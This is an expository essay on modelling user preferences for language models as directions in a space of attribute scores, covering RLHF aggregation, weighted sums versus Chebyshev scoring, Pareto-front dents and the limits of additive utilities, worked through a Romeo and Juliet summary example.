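# User preferences as directions in a space of attributes: what the geometry captures and what it misses

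## How a preference becomes a direction

A language model such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude can answer one question in many ways, and people differ over which answer is best. One family of methods scores each answer on several attributes, such as helpfulness and verbosity. It then represents a user's preferences as a direction in the space of those scores, such as a certain amount towards helpfulness and a certain amount away from verbosity. With two attributes, a single angle is all the system records about a user's preferences. Whether such a compact representation can capture real preferences is partly a mathematical question and partly an empirical one, and both parts depend on how developers tune language models to human preferences.

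### Tuning a model on human preferences

A language model first learns only to continue text. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives an example from an untuned version of Llama 3.1. Asked to complete a sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006, the model names George W. Bush, then continues with text about state governors, gambling law and plant breeders' rights. Further training turns such a model into an assistant, and reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the classic method for matching its style to human preferences.

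Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) has three steps. Developers first train the language model on sample questions and answers until it responds in that form. They then show people pairs of responses to the same prompt, ask them to mark the better one, and use these comparisons to train a second model, called a reward model, to score the quality of a response to a prompt. Finally, reinforcement learning adjusts the language model towards responses with higher scores, usually with a penalty for moving far from its starting point. RLHF is now one of several training stages. Lambert lists it alongside instruction training and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, and describes its role as shaping style and qualities that are hard to specify.

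The reward model is usually a language model too, with a small extra layer that turns its final internal state into a single score. Its training relies on the Bradley–Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons in which the probability of preferring one response to another depends only on the difference of their scores. If two responses have scores s₁ and s₂, then

P(first preferred to second) = e^s₁ / (e^s₁ + e^s₂) = σ(s₁ − s₂), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

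If two responses have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of being chosen. A lead of one point raises the higher-scoring response's chance to 73%, and a lead of three raises it to 95%. Adding the same constant to every score doesn't change these probabilities. Training sets the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, which means minimising −log σ(s_chosen − s_rejected) over all the pairs. The loss for a pair is 0.13 if the reward model scores the chosen response two points above the rejected one, and 2.13 if it scores it two points below.

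### Why one score serves an average user

The formula has no term for the person choosing. Suppose three people compare three summaries of *Romeo and Juliet*. Summary A is long and thorough, B is medium-length, and C is a few lines long. A student preparing for an exam ranks them A, B, C. A theatre-goer ranks them B, C, A, and someone with two minutes to spare ranks them C, B, A. A developer who pools their choices finds that B beats A, B beats C, and C beats A, each in two comparisons out of three.

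*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves that, with unlimited comparisons and enough freedom in setting the scores, a Bradley–Terry reward model trained on pooled choices like these ranks responses by their Borda count. A response's Borda count is its average probability of winning against the alternatives. Against a randomly drawn rival, B wins two times in three, C one in two and A one in three. Tuning therefore pushes the language model towards B for everybody, and the student's favourite, A, comes last. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) explains that the Borda count rewards broad acceptability over strong support, so it tends to rank compromise answers above polarising ones, as it does here with B, the only summary that none of the three readers ranks last.

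Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Control of LLMs for Diverse User Preferences*, called the outcome an "average-user" preference. The phrase is apt but slightly misleading, because the fitted score need not match the average value users place on a response. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, constructed a case with three equally common types of user. The first type values a long summary at 4, a medium one at 1 and a short one at 0. The second values short at 4, medium at 1 and long at 0, and the third values medium at 1 and the others at 0. On average, long and short are worth 1.33 each and medium only 1. Yet when medium is compared with either rival, two of the three types lean towards medium, and a randomly drawn user picks it about 50.3% of the time, which is enough for the reward model to rank it first. This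 happens because a comparison records which response a person preferred but not by how much, so two types' mild preferences for medium outweigh the other type's strong preference for its rival.

The loss can fall on people who have a lot at stake. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine an assistant for college applicants. Most of the applicants are well off and would rather not read about a grant for low-income students, so their feedback trains the assistant to mention it less. This helps the majority a little but badly harms the low-income applicants.

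*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) examines how bad the outcome can be for users on average. It compares the best average satisfaction that any tuned model could reach with what a given method delivers. For RLHF, the worst-case ratio of the two can grow exponentially with β, which measures how closely each user's choices follow that user's own likes. A rival method, which optimises against the pairwise choices directly, keeps the ratio to about β/2, and no method can guarantee much better. So some of the loss comes from how RLHF combines users' preferences, and a better way of combining them would remove it. But even with the best method, a single model still gives the student and the hurried reader the same summary.

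### Several scores and a direction

The alternative is to keep the attributes apart for as long as possible. In place of one number, the reward model returns a reward vector r(x, y), the list of scores that response y to prompt x receives, one per attribute. Wang and colleagues trained such a model on ratings instead of comparisons: it learned to predict the marks that human raters or GPT-4 had given each response on each attribute, and they rescaled every attribute to run from 0 to 100. On a scale like that, let the three summaries have these (helpfulness, verbosity) scores:

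- A: (80, 85)
- B: (70, 40)
- C: (50, 15)

The user enters as a preference direction v, a vector of length one whose components indicate how much the user wants more or less of each attribute. The score of a response for that user is the dot product

v · r = v₁ × helpfulness + v₂ × verbosity.

Turning a reward vector into one number with a weighted sum like this is called linear scalarization. A user with direction (1, 0) cares only about helpfulness, so the summaries score 80, 70 and 50, and A wins. Wang and colleagues use direction (0.8, −0.6) to illustrate a user who wants less verbose answers. It gives A 64 − 51 = 13, B 56 − 24 = 32 and C 40 − 9 = 31, so B wins narrowly. With direction (0.71, −0.71), a point of verbosity lowers the score as much as a point of helpfulness raises it, and C wins. The full rankings match those of the student, the theatre-goer and the hurried reader. When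 their preferences were pooled into one score, their disagreement looked like noise around B. Here one reward model serves all three, and only v differs between them.

The arithmetic can be shown on a graph where each summary is a point, with helpfulness increasing to the right and verbosity increasing upwards, and v is an arrow from the origin. All points with the same score for that user lie on a straight line at right angles to the arrow. As this line slides in the arrow's direction, the score increases, so the last summary it touches is the user's choice.

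A direction can always be used to choose a summary, because at least one existing summary scores highest along it. Some earlier methods instead asked users for target scores, but a user who asks for helpfulness 80 and verbosity 15 may be asking for a summary that nobody could write.

Fixing the length of v at one discards information about how consistently a person chooses, so two users can share a direction even if only one of them chooses almost at random. The Bradley–Terry formula can take these scores as its input, with the probability of choosing y₁ over y₂ equal to σ(β v · (r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))), but β has to be set separately. With β at 0.1, the theatre-goer picks B over A 87% of the time and B over C only 52%.

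### An angle is an exchange rate

With two attributes, a single angle specifies a direction. Mao, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Preference Alignment via Directional Neighborhood Consensus*, write v = (cos θ, sin θ), where θ is zero for pure helpfulness and becomes more negative as the user's dislike of verbosity grows. The choice between A and B switches where their scores are equal. A has 10 more points of helpfulness and 45 more of verbosity, so 10 cos θ + 45 sin θ = 0, which gives tan θ = −10/45 and an angle of about −12.5 degrees. B and C differ by 20 points of helpfulness and 25 of verbosity, so tan θ = −0.8 and the choice switches at about −38.7 degrees.

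| Angle | Helpfulness the user would give up to remove one point of verbosity | Score of A | Score of B | Score of C | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 0 | 80 | 70 | 50 | A |
| −12.5° | 0.22 | 59.7 | 59.7 | 45.6 | A or B |
| −36.9°, i.e. (0.8, −0.6) | 0.75 | 13 | 32 | 31 | B |
| −38.7° | 0.80 | 9.4 | 29.7 | 29.7 | B or C |
| −45°, i.e. (0.71, −0.71) | 1 | −3.5 | 21.2 | 24.7 | C |

The second column shows what an angle means. Moving from B to C removes 25 points of verbosity but lowers helpfulness by 20. The theatre-goer would give up 0.75 points of helpfulness to remove one point of verbosity, so at most 18.75 for this move, and stays with B. The hurried reader would give up as many as 25 and moves to C. A preference direction is an exchange rate between two attributes or, when there are more than two, a set of exchange rates, one for each pair.

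This reading shows that an angle assumes a constant rate and depends on the units of the scores. A user at −36.9 degrees gives up the same 0.75 points to cut verbosity from 85 to 84 as to cut it from 15 to 14, although a reader might well find the first cut a relief and the second a nuisance. If the raters had marked verbosity from 0 to 50 instead, the theatre-goer's rate would double to 1.5 and the angle would become −56.3 degrees, though their taste had not changed. An angle is therefore meaningful only with the reward model that produced the scores, and the same angle under two reward models may describe users with different tastes.

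Equal turns of the arrow can also have unequal effects. Among these summaries, B remains the choice from −13 to −38 degrees, and C replaces it at −39. A model that writes its own responses has many more than three to choose from, so each change in the chosen response should be smaller, but the spacing of the changes still depends on which responses are available.

The available options also determine which compromises are worth considering. The Pareto front is the set of options that cannot be improved on one attribute without loss on another. For users who want more helpfulness and less verbosity, A, B and C are all on the front. A fourth summary at (60, 60) would not be, because B is both more helpful and shorter. The front also depends on whether users want more or less of each attribute. If they wanted more verbosity, A would beat B and C on both attributes and be the only one of the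 three on the front.

*Which Preferences to Train On?* (Lee, Cho and Park, 2026) uses a second convention, in which a user is described by weights that are never negative and add up to one, with no condition on the length of the vector. On the scores above, every such user would choose A, even one who put all the weight on verbosity. To represent a taste for brevity, one has to replace verbosity with conciseness, scored as 100 minus verbosity. The theatre-goer's (0.8, −0.6) then becomes weights of 0.57 on helpfulness and 0.43 on conciseness, the summaries score 52.1, 65.7 and 65.0, and the ranking is the same as before. The two conventions give the same rankings once the sign of every attribute is fixed in advance. Unit vectors let the sign differ between users, which suits an attribute like verbosity, since some people want more of it and others less. Wang and colleagues used only part of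 that freedom, keeping their angles between −45 and 0 degrees because helpfulness and verbosity scores tend to rise together, so that a model tuned for helpfulness becomes wordier anyway.

When all the weights are positive, the response with the highest weighted sum lies on the Pareto front, because improving one attribute without lowering the others would raise the sum. But a front can also contain points that do not have the highest weighted sum for any direction.

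### Directions in scores, in weights and in activations

Researchers also speak of directions in two other spaces, which can cause confusion. The space of reward scores has one named axis for each attribute, often two in all. A direction in this space describes a person's preferences and is used to rank finished texts, regardless of who or what wrote them.

A model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, form a far larger space. In *Tangent Space Fine-Tuning for Directional Preference Alignment in Large Language Models*, Erdogan (2026) tuned a model with about a billion weights once for helpfulness and once for verbosity, and recorded each change as a vector, τ_help and τ_verb. A user's setting is the pair of multipliers λ₁ and λ₂ in θ = θ₀ + λ₁τ_help + λ₂τ_verb, where θ₀ is the original weights and θ is now the adjusted weights, not an angle. The vectors describe changes to this model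 and have no meaning for another.

Activations are the temporary numbers that a model computes while it processes a text. A steering vector is added to them to strengthen or weaken a trait in the output. To get one, Subbiah, Hall and McKeown (2026), in *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation*, average a layer's activations over responses that show a trait, such as a formal tone, and subtract the average over responses that lack it. While the model writes, they multiply this vector by a strength α and add it to the activations at that layer. If α is too large, the text becomes incoherent. This problem doesn't arise in the space of scores, because v only ranks what already exists.

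The two spaces are connected when a user's preferences set the multipliers on steering vectors. *Steerable Chatbots* (Bo, Passarella-Ward et al., 2025) describes a user by a list of these strengths. Setting cost to −100 moves restaurant suggestions towards cheap chains, and setting it to +100 moves them towards Michelin stars. The list resembles a preference direction, but it specifies how strongly to steer the model, whereas v specifies which trade-offs the user would accept. Doubling a strength need not double the effect on a score, so the relationship between strength and score has to be measured.

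### What each kind of evidence can test

Mathematical results hold for every user who meets their assumptions. They can establish that no direction selects a certain response, or that none reproduces a certain pattern of choices, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A, but they can't establish how many people choose that way. Rating data can show how attributes are related. If raters nearly always mark the same responses as both helpful and verbose, a user has fewer combinations of the two attributes to choose from than a drawing with perpendicular axes suggests.

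Training experiments test whether one model can adjust its writing as v changes. Wang and colleagues' Directional Preference Alignment, for example, puts v into the prompt. When the same reward model is used for both training and grading, success means only that the model does well on those scores, and readers may judge the writing differently. Interventions on weights and activations test the narrower question of whether a model has separate internal controls for separate traits. Even if a control for verbosity works perfectly, it doesn't show whether anyone would trade brevity for other attributes at a constant rate.

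Other work infers the directions from users' choices. *Steerable Pluralistic Policy Alignment from Anonymized Crowd Feedback* (2026), for instance, presents a way to learn a shared set of preference directions from the pooled, anonymous choices of many people. Studies of this kind can show that a few directions predict choices better than a single score. They are weaker evidence about why people made those choices, because different explanations of a preference can predict the same choices.

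Users can judge the result only in trials with people, which are few and vary in size. Bo and colleagues tested their interfaces on 14 participants. *PRISM-X* (2026), an experiment on personalised tuning, brought back 530 of the 1,500 people in an earlier study. They were born in 52 countries, though more than two in five came from the United Kingdom or the United States.

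## Which responses a direction can select

A response can be on the Pareto front, meaning that no other response is better on one attribute without being worse on another, and still not rank first under any preference direction. Suppose a fourth summary of *Romeo and Juliet*, D, scores 60 on helpfulness and 35 on verbosity. For users who want more helpfulness and less verbosity, D joins A (80, 85), B (70, 40) and C (50, 15) on the Pareto front because it is less verbose than A and B and more helpful than C, but no direction ranks it first.

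### A summary in a dent

On the graph of helpfulness against verbosity, the line from B to C has its midpoint at (60, 27.5). The midpoint is as helpful as D and 7.5 points less verbose, so anyone who dislikes verbosity scores it above D. Because a weighted sum is linear, the midpoint's score is the average of B's and C's, so at least one of them must also score above D. A summary with helpfulness 60 would need a verbosity below 27.5 to score highest for some user.

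The result also covers users with stranger tastes, such as a wish for long or unhelpful summaries. D lies inside the triangle with corners A, B and C, and its scores are a weighted average of theirs:

D = (3A + 2B + 8C) / 13, so v · D = (3 v · A + 2 v · B + 8 v · C) / 13 for every v.

A weighted average of numbers can't exceed the largest of them. Among users who want helpfulness and brevity, D comes closest to winning when the preference direction is −38.7 degrees, where B and C tie at 29.7 and D scores 25.0.

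The convex hull of a set of points is the smallest region without dents that contains them all, like the area inside a rubber band stretched around pins. Maximising v · r always selects a point on the edge of the hull. With more than two attributes, the sliding line of the earlier graph becomes a flat surface, or hyperplane. *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses this picture to explain why fixed weights find only the convex parts of a front. Any method that trains a model to maximise v · r, including Directional Preference Alignment, has the same limit.

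Sometimes this limit does no harm. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) gives the example of a mine that yields several minerals, where the weights are market prices and the weighted sum is the money earned. Whatever the prices, some plan on the hull earns at least as much as any plan inside it, so the owner can ignore the inside plans. Likewise, nobody who trades helpfulness for brevity at a constant rate needs D. The limit does matter for people who would choose D over both B and C, because no direction represents their preferences.

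### Randomising between B and C

A common reply is that a language model doesn't have to give the same answer every time. If it writes B half the time and C the other half, its average scores are (60, 27.5), which are better than D's. Other proportions give the other points on the line from B to C, so mixing the two responses removes the dent.

The reply is correct about averages. A policy is a rule for choosing what to do, in this case which response to write. *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (Qiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) explains that weighted sums can find every Pareto-optimal policy if policies may randomise, but can miss some if policies must be deterministic, always doing the same thing in the same situation. Mixing two policies can give any average between theirs, so the set of achievable averages has no dents. *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective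 Markov Decision Processes* (2026) proves, for the decision problems it studies, that a mixture of at most K deterministic policies is enough for K objectives, so two would be enough for helpfulness and verbosity.

But the user gets only one response to each request, either B, which is wordier than D, or C, which is less helpful, so a person who wanted D never gets it. The averages matter to someone who reads a hundred summaries a month and cares about the total reading time, but much less to someone who needs one summary tonight.

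Randomising also gives the user little control over the mixture. At −38.7 degrees, B, C and all their mixtures tie, so the angle doesn't determine which mixture the user gets. On either side of that angle, B or C wins outright. Qiu and colleagues likewise warn that weights can give poor control over the solution even when weighted sums can reach the entire front.

The usual penalty for moving far from the starting model breaks the ties. Jiang, Huang and Chen (2026), in *SURF*, show that with such a penalty each choice of weights has exactly one optimal policy, and that varying the weights covers the whole front of average reward minus penalty. For a single prompt, the optimal policy writes response y with a probability proportional to

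π₀(y) · e^(v · r(y) / c),

where π₀(y) is the starting model's probability of writing y and c is the strength of the penalty. If the four summaries start out equally likely and c is 5, a user at −38.7 degrees gets B and C about 41.5% of the time each, D 16% and A less than 1%. D now appears, but only because the penalty preserves some of the starting model's variety. At every angle it remains less likely than the best of A, B and C, unless the starting model already favoured it.

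### Whether real fronts have dents

Researchers disagree about how much this matters for language models. Lu and colleagues argue that fixed weights are especially inadequate in reinforcement learning on a model's own outputs, because the average rewards depend on the model's parameters in a highly non-convex way. Jiang and colleagues accept this but point out that the same problem can be convex if a policy is described by its probabilities instead. Both can be right, because the second argument assumes the model can adopt any probabilities over responses, whereas a real network, trained for a limited time, may not reach the policies that the theory allows.

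The shape of a front is hard to infer from training results. Lu and colleagues trained the open-weight model Qwen3-8B on mathematics problems for accuracy, conciseness and clarity, and increased the reward whenever a new version of the model extended the front. In one accuracy-focused comparison, average accuracy over the front rose from 0.832 with fixed weights to 0.850, while average length fell from 701 tokens to 619. With balanced weights, accuracy fell from 0.832 to 0.825. The gains may come from reaching a dent in the front, or from better training towards points that fixed weights could have reached.

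An experiment with simulated robots in *Preference Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* supports the second possibility. Ambadkar, Panda and colleagues (2026) kept the weighted sum and changed only when the weights are applied during each update. They measured hypervolume, the volume of outcomes that a front improves on, bounded by a fixed reference point. For a humanoid that trades speed against energy use, training collapsed to a single point when the weights were applied early, and applying them late raised hypervolume from 150,000 to 376,000. A weighted sum can therefore miss much of a front for reasons unrelated to dents.

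Gu, Wang and colleagues (2025) examined the shape of a front directly in *ParetoHqD*. They scored each response in HH-RLHF, a dataset of 160,000 prompts with responses, using one reward model for harmlessness and another for helpfulness. The front was convex, so they had to construct a subset of the data with a dent in it to test the concave case. The convex front is encouraging for weighted sums, but it pools responses to different prompts. A user chooses among responses to one prompt, and those can have a dent even if the pooled front has none. A more relevant test would score many responses to each of many prompts and count how often a response like D appears.

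### Scoring by the largest shortfall

A different rule, Chebyshev (also spelled Tchebycheff) scoring, can select D from the same four summaries. It starts from an ideal point that combines the best available score on each attribute, which here is (80, 15), A's helpfulness and C's verbosity. It then multiplies each response's shortfall on each attribute by a weight and chooses the response whose largest weighted shortfall is smallest. With equal weights, that response is D.

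| Summary | Shortfall in helpfulness | Excess verbosity | Largest shortfall | Weighted sum for direction (0.8, −0.6) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 70 | 70 | 13 |
| B | 10 | 25 | 25 | 32 |
| C | 30 | 0 | 30 | 31 |
| D | 20 | 20 | 20 | 27 |

On the graph, points with equal Chebyshev scores form a right-angled corner instead of a straight line, and a corner can reach into a dent. Users with different weights can still prefer different responses. D wins when a point of helpfulness counts 0.67 to 1.25 times as much as a point of verbosity. C wins below that range. B wins above it until helpfulness counts seven times as much, and A wins beyond that.

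Qiu and colleagues prove that varying the weights covers every Pareto-optimal policy, whether or not policies may randomise. The rule can also let in slightly worse options, because it ignores everything except the largest shortfall. A summary at (60, 30) would tie with D although it is equally helpful and shorter. A smooth version avoids such ties by replacing the largest shortfall with

μ · ln(e^(λ₁s₁/μ) + e^(λ₂s₂/μ)),

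where s₁ and s₂ are the shortfalls, λ₁ and λ₂ are their weights, and μ sets the amount of smoothing. With equal weights of one and μ = 5, the summary at (60, 30) scores 21.6 and D 23.5, and the lower score wins. Too much smoothing brings back the original problem. At μ = 20, B scores 32.7 and D 33.9, so B beats D again. *Smooth Tchebycheff Scalarization for Multi-Objective Optimization* (2024) proves that, under mild conditions, every Pareto-optimal solution is reachable if μ is small enough, and that any μ will do if the front is convex.

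Chebyshev scoring also measures what a user loses when the model randomises. *gTLO* (2022), a method for reinforcement learning with nonlinear scores, distinguishes the score of an average outcome from the average of the scores. The two are the same for a weighted sum but can differ under Chebyshev scoring. If a model writes B two-thirds of the time and C one-third, its average outcome has a largest shortfall of 16.7, which beats D's 20. But the individual summaries have largest shortfalls of 25 and 30, which average 26.7, so D is better for a person who judges each summary as it arrives. A developer who applies Chebyshev scoring to averages will therefore train the model to alternate between B and C. *A Single Deep Preference-Conditioned Policy for Learning Pareto Coverage Sets* (2026) proves that smooth Chebyshev scoring of averages gives exactly one Pareto-optimal average for each set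 of positive weights and that these averages cover the front. This fixes the poor control that a weighted sum gives along the edge from B to C, but the user still gets either B or C each time.

Relying on an ideal point also has a drawback, because a new response can change the choice among the existing ones. Suppose we add a fifth summary at (95, 90), very helpful and extremely long. The ideal becomes (95, 15), D's largest shortfall grows to 35, and B's stays at 25. B therefore replaces D as the choice, even though the fifth summary ranks last. Adding a response can't change how a weighted sum ranks the others, because each response's score depends only on that response. The ideal may also be unknown during training. *GraphAllocBench* (2026), a set of resource-allocation problems, handles this with an estimate that is updated as the system finds better outcomes. Smooth Chebyshev scoring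 gave the most robust results there on strongly non-convex fronts.

### A direction drawn from the ideal point

Gu and colleagues also describe a user by a "direction", but unlike v, theirs is a ray from the ideal point through a compromise point. The user's weights, which add up to one, place the compromise point between the worst and best scores in the data. With weights of 0.3 on helpfulness and 0.7 on conciseness (100 minus verbosity), the compromise among the four summaries has a helpfulness of 50 + 0.3 × 30 = 59 and a conciseness of 15 + 0.7 × 70 = 64, which is a verbosity of 36. The ray from (80, 15) through (59, 36) passes through D.

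A preference direction v gives an exchange rate between attributes, while a ray gives a ratio between shortfalls, in this case a shortfall of one point in helpfulness for each point in brevity. Responses count as suitable if they lie close to the ray, so a ray can select responses in a dent in the Pareto front. For each of 11 settings of the weights, Gu and colleagues took the responses on or near the Pareto front and selected the 100 nearest the ray. They fine-tuned a copy of Llama-2 7B, a 2023 model, on each set of 100, then trained each copy further on selected responses that the tuned models had written.

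On the subset with a dent, choosing the training responses by weighted sum selected none from the dent, while choosing them by ray selected some. Rays also gave more varied models on the original convex data. There, the responses chosen by weighted sum were scattered and overlapped heavily between users, because responses with very different trade-offs can have the same sum. That isn't necessarily a fault for a user whose exchange rate makes B and C equal, since that user is indifferent between them, but a model trained on both doesn't learn a consistent style.

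Gu and colleagues also blame weighted sums for degenerate text, such as endless repetition, but most of the improvement they report came from training on a few good responses. Their full method produced degenerate text in 7% of responses, against 31% to 50% for four of the five rival methods. With equally small training sets, the rate was 6.7% when they chose the responses by weighted sum and 6.1% when they used rays.

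Selecting from a stored front is another way to avoid a fixed weighted sum, and *Evolutionary Soups* (2026) does so with merged models.

### Nonlinear scores in training

A rule that ranks finished summaries well may still be a poor target for training. *Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL* (2025) compared Chebyshev scoring with the weighted sum on small reinforcement learning problems. Chebyshev did better in one experiment and the weighted sum did better in another.

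Ambadkar and colleagues tried several nonlinear scores on their control tasks, and all of them made training worse. They used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard algorithm that limits how far one update can change the probability of an action. The limit suits a score with fixed weights. A nonlinear score shifts its emphasis between attributes from one batch of data to the next, so the same limit becomes too loose for some updates and too tight for others. One of the scores used a formula much like the smooth one above. It behaved like a weighted sum with a lot of smoothing and made training unstable with little, and they found no setting in between that worked. Another gave more weight to attributes close to a minimum acceptable level, where small errors in the estimates produced huge weights. They describe these failures without giving numerical results, and they leave Chebyshev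 scoring itself for future work.

The evidence is mixed on whether Chebyshev scoring keeps language models from sacrificing one objective for others. *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment* (Lu and Jiang, 2026) compared nine ways of combining accuracy, conciseness and clarity on mathematics problems. On Qwen2.5-1.5B-Base, both smooth Chebyshev scoring and the weighted sum improved conciseness and clarity, but accuracy fell. On the newer Qwen3-1.7B-Base, smooth Chebyshev scoring improved all three, and only the weighted sum sacrificed one for the others.

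Lu and Jiang trace such losses to how an attribute varies with the combined score. In a small training step, an attribute improves if responses that score well on it tend to have a high combined score, and declines if they tend to have a low one. Suppose a model starts by writing A, B, C and D equally often, and trains towards direction (0.8, −0.6). Under idealised updates, its average helpfulness falls from 65 to about 61 before rising to 70, when it writes only B. Helpfulness initially falls because A, the most helpful summary, has by far the lowest combined score and disappears first. A run that stops early would leave the model less helpful than it was, even though the direction rewards helpfulness.

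Zhang, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *A Tale of Two Problems*, report success using weighted Chebyshev scoring to decide how much each part of the training data should count when tuning a one-billion-parameter Llama model. They used HelpSteer, a dataset with ratings for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. Their method reached a hypervolume of 0.025, while two rivals stayed below 0.0001. The settings they report put a weight of 0.96 on one attribute and 0.01 on each of the others, so they test the extremes of the front. Weighted sums can usually reach those extremes too, and the settings don't test the middle, where a response like D sits.

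### Even steps in the weights, uneven steps along the front

Even on a front without dents, moving a slider evenly through the weights can change the results unevenly. Suppose a penalised model chooses only between B and C, with a penalty strength of 2 and equal starting probabilities. If the user puts weight w on helpfulness and 1 − w on conciseness, the model writes B with probability σ((45w − 25) / 2). At nine of the eleven settings 0, 0.1, 0.2, …, 1, the model writes one of the two summaries at least 96% of the time. At the other two, 0.5 and 0.6, it writes B 22% and 73% of the time.

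Jiang and colleagues correct this by measuring distance along the front. Let Φ(w) be the fraction of the front's length that the solution has covered when the weight reaches w. The weights at which Φ equals 0, 1/N, 2/N and so on up to 1 give N + 1 evenly spaced solutions. In the example, with distance measured by average rewards, five evenly spaced solutions need weights of about 0, 0.51, 0.56, 0.60 and 1.

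For a single prompt, they show that the solution moves at a speed of exactly √(w² + (1 − w)²) / c times the variance of the difference between the two attribute scores, taken over the responses the model currently writes. The solution therefore moves fastest when the model splits its probability between responses with very different trade-offs. For harder problems, their method starts with evenly spaced weights, trains briefly, measures the gaps between neighbouring solutions, adjusts the weights to even out those gaps, and repeats.

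They tested it on summaries of Reddit posts with Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a small model, using one reward model for quality and one for factual faithfulness. With even weights, the standard deviation of the gaps was 65% of their mean. The correction reduced this to 30% and raised hypervolume from 3.76 to 4.03. The ratio of the largest gap to the smallest fell from 5.9 to 2.9, but this figure varied widely between test batches of 64 prompts. The correction makes a slider more useful but doesn't extend its range. Combined with a weighted sum, it spaces the solutions that the sum can reach more evenly, but the sum still can't reach D.

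### Units and length

*Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies* (2026) lists sensitivity to scale among the weaknesses of weighted sums. If verbosity is marked from 0 to 50, as in the earlier example, the summaries become A (80, 42.5), B (70, 20), C (50, 7.5) and D (60, 17.5). The hurried reader's direction, (0.71, −0.71), previously selected C. Now B scores 35.4 and C scores 30.1, so the same direction selects B.

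A change of units can't make a direction select D, however, because stretching an axis keeps straight lines straight and so leaves D inside the triangle. With Chebyshev scoring, a change of units can change the winner even if the weights stay equal. On the new scale, D's largest shortfall is still 20 but B's falls to 12.5, so B wins. Chebyshev scoring can still select D, but only with different weights.

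The length of v matters less than its units for picking the best response. Multiplying v by a positive number multiplies every score by that number and leaves the ranking unchanged, so we can set the length to one without changing which response is best.

The length of a user's unnormalised weight vector does matter in a Bradley–Terry model. It equals β, which has to be set separately once v has length one. Weights of (0.08, −0.06) and (0.8, −0.6) have the same direction, but the first user chooses B over D 62% of the time and the second more than 99% of the time. β doesn't show why the two users differ, since a low value can mean that the user barely cares or cares but judges carelessly.

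The length of v also matters in penalised training. The optimal policy depends on v · r / c, so doubling the length of v has the same effect as halving the penalty c. If the length is fixed at one, the developer's choice of c determines how far the model moves from its starting point for every user, however much or little that user cares.

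## Preferences that no single direction represents

A weighted sum misses D because it trades helpfulness against verbosity at the same rate everywhere. The difference between two responses' scores is v · (r₁ − r₂), so the predicted preference depends only on the difference between their reward vectors. If that difference stays the same, the prediction does too, even when both responses become 15 points wordier or the prompt changes. Many ordinary preferences do change in such cases.

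### Same gap, opposite choice

In each row below, the longer response wins the first comparison and loses the second, although it is longer by the same amount both times. Each pair of numbers gives a response's helpfulness and verbosity.

| What the user wants | First comparison | Second comparison |
|---|---|---|
| About 150 words | 150 words over 50 words | 150 words over 250 words |
| Verbosity of 50 at most | (70, 40) over (60, 30) | (60, 45) over (70, 55) |
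| Detail, but only in a helpful answer | (80, 60) over (80, 30) | (20, 30) over (20, 60) |
| A length that suits the task | For an essay, (80, 85) over (70, 40) | For a quick reminder, (70, 40) over (80, 85) |

Someone who picks a medium-length summary doesn't necessarily prefer that length. The theatre-goer disliked every extra point of verbosity but chose B because the shorter C was much less helpful. Offering a summary that is shorter than B and equally helpful could show whether someone prefers a medium length. The theatre-goer would take it, but a reader who wants about 150 words might not.

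A veto is a limit that no other merit can make up for. Someone asking for medical advice might reject any answer with an accuracy score below 90. A large weight on accuracy can imitate this, but it distorts other choices. If helpfulness runs from 0 to 100, every answer with accuracy 90 beats every answer with accuracy 89 only if one point of accuracy outweighs 100 points of helpfulness. With that weight, an answer with accuracy 96 and helpfulness 10 also beats one with accuracy 95 and helpfulness 90. Both pass the veto, and almost anyone would prefer the second.

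Weights that change with the prompt are a milder problem, since a direction can still describe the user's choices within each prompt. But if the direction v can change freely between prompts, choices on one prompt give no information about choices on the next, so a useful model needs a rule for how the weights depend on the prompt.

### When attributes can be scored separately

An additive score can represent more preferences than a fixed direction can, but not all of them. It gives each attribute its own curve and adds the results, as in u₁(helpfulness) + u₂(length). A curve for length that peaks at 150 words represents the first user in the table. A curve for accuracy that drops by more than 100 points when accuracy falls below 90 represents the veto without distorting choices among the answers that pass. No pair of curves represents the reader who wants detail only in helpful answers,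 because for that reader the value of length depends on helpfulness.

Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa set out the conditions for an additive score in *Decisions with Multiple Objectives* (1976), the standard text of multi-attribute utility theory. With three or more attributes, the main condition is mutual preferential independence, which means that a user's trade-offs within any group of attributes don't depend on the levels of the other attributes. If a user trades helpfulness for brevity at one rate when an answer is accurate and at another when it is not, no additive score can represent that user's preferences. If the condition holds, along with some technical ones such as continuity, an additive score exists.

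A different condition applies when there are only two attributes. Suppose that, at one level of helpfulness, a reader would give up 10 points of helpfulness to cut verbosity from 80 to 60, and also 10 points to cut it from 40 to 30. Then the two cuts must be worth equal amounts of helpfulness at every other level too, whether that amount is 5 points or 20.

A stricter condition, additive independence, applies when the outcome is uncertain, as when a model's summaries vary from one occasion to the next. Suppose one model writes (80, 15) or (50, 85) with equal probability, and another writes (80, 85) or (50, 15) with equal probability. Each attribute on its own has the same distribution under both models, so the condition requires the user to be indifferent between them. The theatre-goer's direction, (0.8, −0.6), gives both models an average score of 22. A reader who particularly wants to avoid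 a summary that is both long and unhelpful would choose the second model, so no additive utility function represents that reader's preferences.

A fixed direction also requires every curve to be a straight line, so a reader can meet all of Keeney and Raiffa's conditions and still have no preference direction.

### Cycles in one person's choices

No score, linear or not, can represent a cycle of preferences. If a user prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, then A would have to score higher than itself.

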